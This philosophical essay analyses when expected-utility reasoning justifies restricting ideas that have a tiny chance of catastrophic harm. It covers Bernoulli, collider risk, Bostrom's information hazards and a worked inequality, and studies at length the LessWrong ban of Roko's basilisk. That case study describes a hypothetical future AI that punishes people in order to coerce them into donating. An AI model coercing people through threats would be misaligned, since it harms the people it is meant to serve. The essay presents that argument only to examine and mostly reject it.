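# Small chances of catastrophic harm from ideas: expected utility and the case for restriction

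## Expected utility, catastrophic risk and hazardous information

Some ideas could contribute to a disaster if they spread, such as a method for making a virus more lethal or a design for a weapon that a small group could build. Governments, journals and researchers sometimes restrict such ideas, which means limiting who learns them or when. Restrictions range from delay and partial redaction to deletion and legal bans. Restriction is easier to defend when the disaster is likely. A more contentious argument supports it even when the disaster is very unlikely, on the grounds that the harm would be large enough to outweigh the benefit of sharing the idea. That argument draws on decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure of the consequences, and on a smaller literature about the harm that true information can do.

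### Probability, utility and expected utility

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard advice in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Insurance against a rare loss is an example. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), first published in Latin in 1738, describes a St Petersburg merchant whose goods are coming from Amsterdam by sea. He can sell them for 10,000 rubles if they arrive, but five ships in a hundred usually sink at that time of year. An insurer charges 800 rubles to cover the cargo.

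The insurance is a bad deal if only rubles count. The merchant gets 9,500 rubles on average without it (95% of 10,000) and a certain 9,200 with it. Bernoulli thought the merchant should average utility, the value an outcome has for the person choosing, because a thousand rubles matter more to a poor person than to a rich one. He proposed that each extra ruble adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns.

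Decision theorists put numbers on such values with a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. They assign a utility of 0 to the worst outcome, an uninsured cargo lost at sea, and 1 to the best, an uninsured cargo safe in port. Then they look for the gamble between those two that the merchant would find exactly as attractive as insuring. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the utility of insuring. For a merchant who owns 1,000 rubles besides the cargo, Bernoulli's rule implies a chance of about 97%, so insuring has a utility of 0.97. Going uninsured has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so this merchant should insure. For a merchant who owns 20,000 rubles, the utility of insuring falls to about 0.93, so going uninsured is better. Bernoulli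 put the dividing line at 5,043 rubles.

Of every hundred merchants who sensibly insure, about ninety-five pay the premium and get nothing back. Defenders of restriction can likewise argue that restricting possibly dangerous ideas can be right even though most of them would have turned out harmless.

Utility need not be selfish, either. A person can prefer giving money away to spending it, and some philosophers take utility to measure how good an outcome is, whoever benefits. Arguments about catastrophe need something like this wider meaning. That requires comparing different people's utility, and there is no agreed way to do so. In practice, people who write about catastrophes often just count lives.

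Bernoulli's merchant could estimate his risk from a record of sunken ships. A particular dangerous idea is first published at most once, so there is no similar record for it, and the probability of harm has to be a degree of belief, which measures from 0 to 1 how confident someone is that a thing will happen. To believe something to degree one in a million is to be as confident of it as that a particular ticket will win a fair lottery with a million tickets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, expected utility theorists often read probability this way, though the mathematics works equally well with objective chances or with the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. People who argue over whether an idea is too risky to publish probably have the last of these in mind, since they disagree about how worried one ought to be rather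 than how worried anyone is.

Part of the case for this rule is von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. One of the conditions, continuity, implies that however bad an outcome is, a person should accept a small enough chance of it for even a modest gain. Many people who balk at risking death for ten dollars would still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a very small chance of death. On this view, a decision about a possible catastrophe always depends on how probable it is as well as how bad it would be.

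Expected utility theory is still the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends, but it has serious critics. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of rival theories, lists infinite or unbounded value as one of the four main challenges to expected utility.

### Small probabilities of very large losses

If an act has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is eight billion divided by a million, or 8,000. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected number is still 8.

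The word "expected" is slightly misleading here, because nobody who does this calculation thinks 8,000 people will die. The figure is an average over a million cases, in 999,999 of which no one dies and in one of which everyone does. It is useful because it allows a remote catastrophe to be compared with ordinary harms on the same scale.

Physicists have argued about this calculation. Around 2000, some members of the public worried that a new collider at Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York State, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it and eventually consume the Earth. One group of physicists used astronomical evidence to show that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this bound safe and stringent. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist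 Kent (2003) multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Kent thought Brookhaven would clearly never have won approval for an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at CERN, the European physics laboratory, told *New Scientist* that the multiplication was "absurd".

A 2-in-100-million chance of catastrophe threatens everyone at once, although to any one person the risk is trivial, about the same as a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Kent defended multiplying the probability by the number of deaths with two assumptions: that communities, like merchants who insure, are averse to risk, and that many deaths are at least as bad for society, per death, as a single one. Given both, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certain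 loss of 120. The second assumption is a moral judgement, and someone who thought each further death mattered a little less than the one before could resist the conclusion.

Kent also made clear that the astronomical evidence set only an upper bound on the probability. The evidence was consistent with a true probability of zero, which is what current physics implied. The figure of 120 was therefore the most that the expected toll could be if the bound held, not an estimate of the toll. With dangerous ideas, too, it is easy to confuse an upper bound with an estimate, and to go from "we cannot rule out a one-in-a-million chance" to "the chance is one in a million".

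Counting only people now alive may also leave out most of what is at stake. An existential catastrophe would end intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically destroy its potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the possible losses are so large that reducing their probability by even a tiny amount could plausibly have very high expected value. Publishing an idea might raise that probability slightly, and the same calculation would then count against publishing it.

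### Information hazards

The vocabulary for this kind of harm comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from false information, which Bostrom considered already obvious enough.

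Bostrom's paper begins from a presumption in favour of knowledge, which he thinks hardly anyone openly rejects. Even creationists who want evolution kept out of schools believe the theory is false, so they are not asking anyone to hide a truth. Still, people readily accept many exceptions. Courts withhold some information from juries to keep them impartial, elections depend on secret ballots, and drug trials work better when patients do not know who is getting the placebo. Bostrom catalogues the ways knowledge can cause harm, but leaves open how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits.

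Bostrom's catalogue includes data hazards, where the danger lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. With an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous even without the details. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough to guide a well-equipped developer, who can work out the rest. A cautious author can sometimes publish a finding and leave out the sequence, but when the finding itself is the hazard, there may be no harmless version to publish.

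An attention hazard can exist even when all the relevant information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to work out which of countless methods is most promising. If the people responsible for defence talk mainly about viral attacks, they hint at where to look. So "anyone could find this online" is less reassuring than it sounds, though it may still be a good reason to think the added risk is small.

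Other information harms the person who learns it. Bostrom imagines a mother on her deathbed whose only son has just died in a distant war. If the letter telling her arrives before she dies, she spends her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. Convergence Analysis, an existential risk research group, notes that this class of harms has no settled name and suggests "knowledge hazards". It complains that some people use "information hazard" to mean only this class. In Bostrom's examples, the harm is mostly limited to one person. To cause a catastrophe, a hazard of this sort would have to reach a great many people or do something extreme to each of them.

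The word "hazard" always refers to a risk, so a paper about a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. When some harm might be possible but nobody has a specific reason to expect it, Convergence Analysis prefers the weaker phrase "potential information hazard". It advises against calling the whole of biology an information hazard, for instance.

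### Truth, danger and justified restriction

Disputes about dangerous ideas often confuse three questions: whether the idea is true, whether spreading it is dangerous, and whether restricting it is justified. Answering one does not settle the others. A false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe is dangerous, although it falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information. The genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus are true information, and Bostrom worried about their public availability as machines for synthesising DNA improved. But he also acknowledged that such research brings better treatments and a better understanding of human vulnerabilities, so the danger alone does not show that anyone should have kept the genomes secret.

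Whether an idea is true affects the probability that it will cause harm, but researchers often have to decide whether to publish a speculative idea before it has been proven. Suppose a researcher gives a proposed method a 1-in-100 chance of working, and thinks that if it does work, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that publication will lead someone to cause a catastrophe with it. Multiplying the two gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe by this route. That is a hundred times smaller than if the method were certain to work, but if the catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected loss is still 8,000 lives, as in the earlier example. That an idea probably doesn't work is therefore a relevant argument against withholding it, but it may not be a sufficient one.

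A real danger does not by itself justify restriction. Bostrom wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may be so large that societies invest too little in it even after accounting for the harm. Sometimes the harm comes from partial information, and the remedy is to publish more. Where some caution is warranted, people can put less effort into finding and spreading certain information without banning it. Bostrom added that restrictions have often served special interests.

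At the same time, Bostrom held that existential risks can deserve substantial concern even if they are very unlikely and very remote. The argument for restriction combines this view with the rule of maximising expected utility and applies them to an idea that someone is about to publish.

1. Publishing this idea has a small chance of leading to a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be so bad that, even after multiplying by that small chance, the expected loss is greater than the expected benefit of publishing.
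3. Restricting the idea would remove enough of the chance to be worth what restriction costs.
4. People should choose the option with the highest expected utility, so they should restrict the idea.

The first three sentences make claims about a particular idea, so whether they are true can vary from idea to idea. Written in symbols, they become the restriction inequality, which compares the expected harm prevented by restricting the idea with everything lost by restricting it. The fourth relies on a general rule of choice, and many of its critics appeal to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a promised reward or threatened harm is so large that it outweighs its tiny probability.

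## The calculation that favours restriction

Someone deciding whether to restrict an idea compares the expected utility of publishing it with that of restricting it. Suppose publication has an expected benefit B and a probability p of leading to a catastrophe of size H. The expected utility of publishing is then B − p·H.

If restriction removes a share s of the probability of harm and a fraction f of the benefit, the remaining probability is (1 − s)·p and the remaining benefit is (1 − f)·B. Restriction also has other drawbacks, C, such as the use of reviewers' time and the resentment of authors. Its expected utility is therefore (1 − f)·B − (1 − s)·p·H − C.

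Restricting is better when this is greater than B − p·H. Cancelling what appears on both sides leaves the restriction inequality:

s·p·H > f·B + C

Only catastrophes that publication would cause count towards p. The share s is 1 if restriction keeps the idea from everyone who would misuse it, and close to 0 if someone else is about to publish the same thing. It is negative if restriction draws attention to the idea and makes misuse more likely. The benefit B is an average, so it includes small chances of large benefits. All the terms have to be in the same unit, and lives are a convenient one. A benefit "worth ten lives" might be a treatment that saves ten people, or many smaller benefits that someone judges equally valuable.

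### The break-even probability

Dividing both sides by s·H gives the break-even probability, the value of p at which restricting and publishing are equally good:

p = (f·B + C) / (s·H)

Suppose an idea could kill all eight billion people alive, and restricting it would halve the chance of that (s = 0.5). Suppose also that the lost benefits and other harms of restriction are together as bad as losing ten lives. The break-even probability is then ten divided by four billion, or one in 400 million. The calculation favours restriction if the probability that the idea would kill everyone, without restriction, is higher than that.

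The researcher with the speculative method earlier put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, which is 400 times the break-even chance. Restriction would lose ten lives but prevent 4,000 expected deaths. If the chance were one in a billion, restriction would prevent only four expected deaths, and the researcher should publish.

The formula can favour restriction only when s is positive. If restricting an idea leaves the risk unchanged or increases it, no value of p justifies the restriction.

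Changing one assumption at a time gives very different thresholds:

| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 400 million |
| Restriction removes the whole risk (s = 1) | 1 in 800 million |
| Restriction removes a thousandth of the risk (s = 0.001) | 1 in 800,000 |
| Restriction costs 100,000 lives rather than ten | 1 in 40,000 |
| The catastrophe kills 80 million people | 1 in 4 million |
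| The catastrophe costs 8 quadrillion lives, counting future generations | 1 in 400 trillion |

Making H or s ten times larger cuts the threshold to a tenth, and making the costs ten times larger raises it tenfold, so the guesses that could be furthest off matter most. A guess of 0.5 for s can be too low by at most a factor of two, but it could easily be a thousand times too high. The costs might be trivial for an obscure blog post and enormous for research that leads to a vaccine. H cannot exceed eight billion if only people now alive count, but it has no obvious limit if future generations do, and no evidence about the idea will settle that moral disagreement. If publication might also prevent a catastrophe, B could be as large as p·H, and people disagree about how often that is so.

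The probability p is often the hardest term to estimate. Two sensible people could easily disagree by a factor of a million about the chance that a given paper leads to human extinction. Suppose a government restricts a million ideas, each restriction causes ten deaths, and s is still 0.5. The policy then causes ten million deaths, whatever the value of p. It prevents four billion expected deaths if each idea has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, but only 4,000 if the true chance is one in a trillion.

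### A deleted post on LessWrong

In 2010, users of LessWrong, a community blog on rationality founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued openly in these terms about a post he had deleted.

The post, by a user called Roko, appeared in July of that year. Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI, built to do what humanity would ideally want, might punish people who had known about existential risks but had not given all their spare income to reducing them, because the prospect of punishment would have encouraged them to donate. The most likely targets would be people who had thought about this argument, so reading the post would supposedly put someone at risk. The post became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Most readers rejected the argument, largely because an AI that already exists gains nothing by using resources to punish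 people for past choices.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic. The announcement of the ban gave two reasons: the post could cause nightmares, and it might give a future AI a motive to carry out such threats. Roko said the idea had already given nightmares to someone at the Singularity Institute, the AI organisation Yudkowsky had helped found. The ban lasted several years and gave the post far more publicity than it would otherwise have had. It had ended by the time *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* appeared on LessWrong around 2015.

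It is unclear how far the ban depended on a small probability of a large harm. In the discussion under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, one commenter separated three motives: the nightmares, a worry that some variant of the argument might work, and outrage that Roko had published something despite believing it to be dangerous. This commenter thought outrage had probably mattered more than the worry about variants, and would have been very surprised if Yudkowsky had given even a 5% chance that a quick fix would make the argument work. Another guessed that Yudkowsky gave about a 10% chance to some workable version. Ten per cent is not a tiny probability, so a ban based on it would need no unusual reasoning, but both figures were guesses about Yudkowsky's beliefs.

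Some of the ban's defenders did rely on tiny probabilities. One wrote that a post is very unlikely to be worth keeping if it makes an AI disaster even "one trillionth of a percent" more likely. That is one chance in 100 trillion. Across eight billion people, the expected loss is 0.00008 of a life, or about two days of one person's life. A post that gave a thousand readers something worth four minutes of life to each of them would outweigh that loss. The claim is therefore only plausible if H includes a vast number of future people, but the commenter did not say that it does.

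A critic replied that nobody could estimate such a probability with any confidence, or even tell whether the post made a bad outcome more or less likely. Deleting posts made the community look paranoid, which might hinder its work on AI safety and so increase the risk it was worried about. If so, restriction also risks harm on the same vast scale as H, and a larger H no longer automatically favours restricting.

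Another critic asked what would stop people who reasoned like this from killing a million people whom they believed to pose a serious risk. In the example above, with s at 0.5 and eight billion lives at stake, the calculation would favour the killings if the probability of catastrophe were above one in 4,000, unless C included something besides the deaths themselves, such as the effects of living in a society where people act this way. Many people would take this as evidence that something is wrong with the rule, though expected utility reasoning about things other than ideas has the same problem.

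### Four quantities and a missing one

The most explicit version of the calculation was a comment, apparently by a user called jimrandomh, in the thread *attention lurkers please say hi*. Another user had suggested that the only question was whether the idea was dangerous. The commenter disagreed, and listed four things to estimate separately:

- the probability that the idea is dangerous
- how large the effect would be if it is
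- the cost of suppressing it, including lost goodwill and credibility
- the cost of not suppressing it, including psychological harm to third parties

The commenter complained that people see a small probability, "round it off to 0", notice that the idea would do little harm if it weren't dangerous, and conclude that they can talk about it. A large enough harm could justify restricting an idea even if the harm is unlikely and the restriction has serious drawbacks.

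The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't follow that ignoring a small probability is always a mistake. People who do so may think the probability is so small that even a vast harm would not outweigh the drawbacks of restriction, or that numbers this small are too unreliable to act on.

The commenter also claimed to have calculated that hearing the idea, discussing it and allowing discussion of it were all harmful by several orders of magnitude, even if the probability of danger were zero. If that were true, the distress the idea caused would have been enough to justify the ban, which weakens the dispute as an example of tiny-probability reasoning. Distress is a likely, modest harm that moderators can weigh in the ordinary way if they know how many people are affected. One sceptic asked whether a significant number of people had been upset or whether this was an urban legend.

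The commenter published no numbers. A critic objected that the sources for the calculation were censored, so nobody could check it, and told the commenter to support the assertions or drop them. With secret hazards in general, the people best placed to estimate p may be unwilling to explain their estimate, and everyone else has to decide how far to trust them.

The list also omitted the term s. As a reply pointed out, "you also have to calculate what the effectiveness of your suppression is". If clumsy tactics make the effectiveness negative, the rest of the calculation doesn't matter. A person could accept the commenter's views about the probability and size of the harm and still conclude that the ban was a mistake.

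The same critic thought that the ban's defenders should have relied mainly on the harm the idea did even if its threat was empty. They could largely explain that harm without describing the supposed danger, so the forum could have had an open policy instead of a secret one, and suppression would have done much less damage. A user in *attention lurkers please say hi* whose own post had breached the ban accepted that some ideas are dangerous, but wanted an explicit rule, some form of appeal, and a private place to hear the reasons if moderators could not give them in public. These changes would reduce C, and so make restriction easier to justify at a given probability, without making the idea less dangerous.

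Someone who thought the information harmful could still oppose deleting it. In December 2010, a comment in the thread *Best career models for doing research?*, apparently by the researcher Carl Shulman, said Roko's post was based on garbled versions of the commenter's work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The commenter saw "pretty good reasons" to think that the information had negative expected value for the overwhelming majority of people exposed to it, because of a small probability of a high impact. But the commenter also thought deleting the post had clearly been a mistake, since more people ended up reading and thinking about it as a result. In the symbols above, p·H was large enough to worry about, but s was negative.

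The commenter added that the estimate was "unstable in the face of new info". We would expect this when most of an expected loss comes from a tiny probability of something terrible. If a new argument lowers the estimated probability by a factor of a thousand, the expected loss falls by the same factor, even though both probabilities may feel like "almost certainly not".

The commenter also responded to the fear that the ban would lead to others. After half an hour, the commenter could not think of another topic with similar features, and offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would not ban one in the next 20 months, excluding things like spam and threats. Someone willing to offer those odds should think the chance of another ban is below about 9%. If that estimate was right, the precedent added little to C.

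In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a LessWrong user turned the same arithmetic against the moderators, describing a promise made seven weeks earlier to increase existential risk by 0.0001% each time someone censored a post or comment on the site. That is one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths for each deletion. If moderators believed the threat, the expected deaths from deletion in the original example would rise from ten to about 8,000, and the break-even probability would rise from 2.5 in a billion to about two in a million.

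The user argued that this was not blackmail, because it changed people's incentives in the way a law does. Moderators had good reasons to ignore the threat. A forum user probably could not raise existential risk by a chosen amount, and giving in would encourage more threats. Anyone who says that a one-in-a-million chance must always count needs a reason like these to discount this one. Roko's critics could also argue that taking imagined threats from a future AI seriously would encourage such threats.

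### The argument from no upside

Yudkowsky later gave a different explanation on Reddit. He said he had been concerned that "some unknown variant" of Roko's argument might be a real hazard, although it had never seemed possible to him that Roko was right. In his view, ideas of this type had no potential benefit to anyone and could only harm the people who thought about them, so the post's "probability of being true was irrelevant".

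Yudkowsky compared it to David Langford's story "BLIT", in which vandals spray-paint walls with an image that destroys the minds of people who see it. We can decide that people shouldn't paint such an image on walls without estimating how likely a particular painting is to work.

This is a dominance argument. One option dominates another if it is never worse and is better in at least one case. On Yudkowsky's view, people lose nothing by not hearing the idea if it is harmless and are better off not hearing it if it is harmful, so not spreading it is the better choice regardless of the probabilities. B and C in the inequality are then both zero, and the condition for restricting becomes s·p·H > 0. Any chance of any harm, even a single sleepless night, is enough, provided that restriction reduces it.

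The argument is sound if its premises are true, and sometimes they nearly are. Posting flashing images that might cause seizures on a forum for people with epilepsy has no obvious benefit, so the forum can ban them without knowing the exact chance of a seizure. But restriction no longer dominates if the idea has a real benefit or restricting it has a real downside, because restricting is then worse in at least one case.

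Suppose the worst an idea could do is cause one death, restricting it would halve the chance of that, and discussing it is worth, to all its readers combined, about a month of one person's life. Restriction is then worthwhile only if the chance of the death is above roughly one in 500. If the chance were one in a million, the harm would have to be more than about 2,000 deaths. So a defender of restriction who admits even a small benefit from discussion has to show either that the harm is fairly likely or that it would be very large, and the second option is again the argument from a tiny probability of enormous harm.

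Roko's post seems to have had some potential benefit, at least if its argument was good. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko was arguing against building the type of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter there argued that if a proposed AI design might fail catastrophically, people should discuss it publicly so they can either refute the objection or abandon the design. Others thought the discussion could improve people's understanding of decision theory, or prepare them for someone trying to manipulate them with a similar argument.

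One reply was that if the argument was dangerous, people should first have discussed it in private, and if it wasn't, it was so bad that there was little point in discussing it. Roko could have made the case against that kind of AI without describing a threat to readers. The critic answered that no private forum included everyone who might build an AI, and that Roko had little reason to trust Yudkowsky's organisation to handle the problem alone. Both sides have a point. A private warning might keep much of the benefit, so f would be less than 1, but it would not reach developers nobody had thought to invite.

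Two other commenters compared ideas to software. One said that a careful programmer takes precautions even when he can see no flaw in some code, and that Yudkowsky was right to treat ideas the same way. The other replied that code becomes safer when many people inspect it, which is a reason for more discussion. The first answered that someone who has no use for a piece of code can choose not to run it, and that public discussion was like running untested code on a critical system. That answer again assumes that the discussion has no value, which was what they disagreed about.

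The ban also did harm. LessWrong users could not discuss the topic there for several years, so they had little opportunity to correct outsiders who thought they believed Roko's argument. Yudkowsky may not have foreseen this, so it is weak evidence that the decision was unreasonable at the time. But it does show that C was not zero, and a dominance argument works only if C is zero.

### The true-or-false dilemma

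Another LessWrong comment defended the ban without estimating any probabilities. The commenter observed that censors usually want to suppress information that would weaken them politically or help others do what the censors want to prevent. The usual objections to censorship are good ones in those cases. In other cases, people have to think again, and should ask whether the information is true and whether an informed reader would want to see it. If the answer to either question is no, the commenter considered censorship acceptable.

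By this reasoning, spreading Roko's post was bad whether or not the post was true. If it was false, it did not deserve protection, and if it was true, reading it was dangerous, so no informed person should want to.

Several people attacked the claim about falsehood. One argued that it can be useful to learn why an idea is false and why somebody might believe it, and that banning the idea also prevents true statements about what is wrong with it. Another said the test should be whether a post is useless, like spam. A third asked whether LessWrong should delete posts about Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because of the possible infinite reward, in case somebody found it convincing.

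The other half of the dilemma is also weaker than it looks. Some truths are upsetting but worth knowing, such as one commenter's example of children learning about death. Even if Roko's argument had been correct and dangerous to read, it might have persuaded some people not to build the AI. A reader who cared about preventing the AI could reasonably want others to read the argument, and perhaps accept some personal risk to read it too.

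One reply showed that the rule allowed far too much censorship. Most fiction is untrue, so the rule would permit censoring most of it, however much people wanted to read it. The dilemma's author accepted the correction and added the condition that there must also be some positive reason to censor. Under the revised rule, showing that a post is false removes only one reason for protecting it, and a moderator who wants to delete it still has to say what harm it would do.

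One user thought that condition was met because the post had "actually hurt actual people". The user found the idea silly but supported keeping it off LessWrong. They would not have removed it from the rest of the internet, though they thought a warning label might be appropriate. They also considered it a legitimate subject for people interested in rationality, who needed to learn to cope with such ideas.

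## Why large effects might be more often bad than good

An idea with a tiny chance of doing vast harm might also have a tiny chance of doing vast good. A LessWrong user raised this objection in July 2010, during the argument over Roko's deleted post. The user suggested that anyone who could estimate the benefit of a good post could also estimate the harm of a bad one by reversing the sign. Someone replied that the two could differ greatly in size. A spam post does far less harm than an average good post does good, while a post containing a design for a hostile AI would do far more.

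The objector accepted both examples, but pointed out that a post could also contain a design for preventing hostile AI or change many powerful people's minds for the better. The objector asked whether there was any reason to think very bad posts were more likely than very good ones, and conceded that such a reason would defeat the objection.

### Adding a vast benefit to the inequality

The restriction inequality already allows for this, since B is an average that includes small chances of large benefits, but it is clearer to give those chances a term of their own. Let q be the probability that publication leads to a vast benefit of size G, and t the share of that probability which restriction removes. B now covers only ordinary benefits. Restricting is better when

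s·p·H > f·B + t·q·G + C

A restriction that keeps an idea from everyone prevents good and bad uses alike, so s and t may be about equal. If they are, and the vast outcomes matter far more than B and C, the decision depends on whether p·H is greater than q·G.

In the earlier example, an idea had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Restricting it halved that chance, which prevented 4,000 expected deaths but lost ten lives. Now suppose the idea also has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion from some other catastrophe, and that restriction halves this chance too. Restriction would then lose 4,010 expected lives and still prevent only 4,000 expected deaths, so the researcher should publish. But if the chance of saving everyone were just 1% smaller than the chance of killing everyone, a difference nobody could hope to measure, restriction would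 lose only 3,970 lives and would again be the better choice.

Treating p and q as equal is a natural starting point for someone with no evidence either way, but it can't be a general rule, because we can invent a vast benefit to offset any vast harm, and then another harm to offset the benefit. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this "the naming game" in *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025). The best-known example is the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, that there might equally be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's own example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. The sensible response is to argue that this future is extremely implausible, not to imagine a future good enough to cancel it out.

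Thorstad was criticising people who argue that even a 1% chance of an enormously valuable future makes the expected stakes high. One of them, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, replied that he had already made an exception for cases where an opposite possibility cancels the first, and that the carols were far less credible than the future he had in mind. The two disagree about how probable that future is, but on either view we have to compare the competing possibilities, so a defender of restriction needs some reason to think that p·H is greater than q·G.

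### The narrow target

One possible reason, which applies to large changes in general, is that only a small share of possible futures is good by human standards. If so, an undirected change big enough to send the world into a very different future will probably send it into a bad one.

The best-known argument that the target is narrow is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail, including the standards people use to revise their morality. He argued that losing just one part of human values could be enough to ruin everything, and imagined several minds that had almost all of them:

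- A mind that lacks boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that values pleasant feelings, but not the things they are about, feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing so.
- A mind that values everything except conscious experience makes real discoveries, but there is nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was not sure this was possible.

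Yudkowsky argued that a very intelligent mind would not notice its mistake, because by the mind's own standards it would not be one. On this view, for instance, boredom reflects a desire for novelty for its own sake, which is a quirk of human evolution. A successful mind does need to try new things to avoid missing opportunities, but only for as long as exploring is useful. Most minds that were trying to maximise something would then settle on the best option they had found and repeat it.

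Yudkowsky said he would be happy with a galactic civilisation of beings very unlike us, whose pleasures he could not understand. But he thought such a future would come about only if something in it cared about variety, experience and discovery, and that most possible minds would not care about these things.

*Value is Fragile* states this conclusion more than it defends it. Yudkowsky said that the full defence relied on about three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. He also acknowledged that not every loss would be fatal. His examples are good evidence that some changes to human values would be disastrous, but they do not show what proportion of changes would be.

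### Value as a product of factors

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* series (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give a more recent version of the argument, with a simple mathematical model. They suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. If the factors are happiness, freedom and diversity, for example, a world of happy and free clones might score very well on the first two and still be a poor future.

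In the model, each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. The average score is 0.5 however many factors there are, but the expected value of the future halves with each extra factor. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03. Three quarters of futures have a value below 0.034, while the best one in a thousand have a value of about 0.48 or more. A single low score can make the product small even when the other scores are high. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.021.

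A simpler version treats each factor as a condition that either holds or fails. Suppose a good future needs ten conditions, and an unguided change has a one-half chance of preserving each, independently of the others. The probability that all ten survive is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

The result depends heavily on the assumed probability of one half. If the change preserves each condition with probability 0.9, all ten survive 35% of the time, and if the probability is 0.99, they survive 90% of the time. The result also assumes that the conditions are independent. If they are always preserved or lost together, for example because they all depend on a decent government, a change that preserves each with probability one half preserves all ten half the time. And many ideas, even important ones, would affect only one or two of the conditions.

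Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there are many factors and that they are easy to get wrong. A future society could have the wrong number of people, mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or let a few people seize the resources of other star systems. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on an unspoilt Earth, and point out that it could still lose most of the possible value. For instance, if more happy lives make the world better, a civilisation that stays on one planet might achieve only a billionth of the value of one spread across a galaxy.

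Some people may reject this because they think freedom and material abundance are enough to make a future about as good as it could be. On that view, a fairly wide range of futures would be that good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "easygoing" and find it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible one, but they do not rule them out.

They also set a higher bar than Yudkowsky does. They count a future as "mostly great" only if it has at least half the value of the best that humanity could realistically achieve. A future that falls short of this could still be wonderful compared with the present, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about futures that contain almost nothing of value. The case for restriction needs something closer to his claim, since nobody would suppress an idea just because it might lead to a wonderful future instead of an even better one.

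### From possible futures to particular ideas

Even if the target is very narrow, so that most possible futures are poor, a given change would not necessarily make our own future worse. That depends on how good our future was going to be without the change.

In the model with ten conditions, suppose the world is heading for a random future, with the same one-in-1,024 chance of success. A large unguided change replaces one random future with another, so it is as likely to help as to hurt, and the symmetry objection holds. Now suppose people are steering fairly well and have a 10% chance of meeting all ten conditions. An unguided change that resets everything cuts their chance to about 0.1%, destroying 99% of the expected value. The narrow-target argument therefore works only if people are better than chance at steering towards a good future.

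Large effects are probably more often bad than good, but we may not be doing very well as it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people with very different moral views, from religious conservatives to environmentalists and socialists, think the present world falls disastrously short of what it could be. If we are already on course to fall short, we have less to lose from a change. In an extreme case, a good future needs a hundred independent conditions, each with an even chance of holding, and the probability of success is about one in 10³⁰. An idea could hardly make that prospect worse unless it led to a future with more suffering than happiness.

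The size of the change matters too. If someone 100 metres from a well sets off in a random direction in the dark, a one-metre step brings them closer to it almost half the time. Walking 100 metres in a straight line does so only a third of the time, and walking more than 200 metres never does. If position had ten dimensions instead of two, as it might if ten different things mattered, the 100-metre walk would help only about once in 17 tries. In this sense, large effects are more often bad than good, while small ones are roughly balanced. But for someone who starts a kilometre from the well, a 100-metre walk is nearly as likely to help as to hurt, even in ten dimensions (it helps about 44% of the time).

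The walker chooses a direction at random, but researchers usually work on problems because they expect the solutions to be useful. Other people then adopt ideas that seem to work, drop those that don't, and change laws and habits to deal with unwanted effects. A new drug is also a large intervention in a complicated system with a narrow range of healthy states, and most randomly chosen chemicals would do a patient no good. Yet prescribed drugs help more often than they harm, because people have selected and tested them.

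Selection does not always favour what is good for everyone. A company may adopt an idea because it is profitable, and a terrorist may adopt one because it is lethal. Selection also works poorly when the first serious mistake is fatal, since nobody is left to learn from it. These problems depend on who would use an idea and how quickly they could correct an error, and have little to do with the proportion of possible futures that are good.

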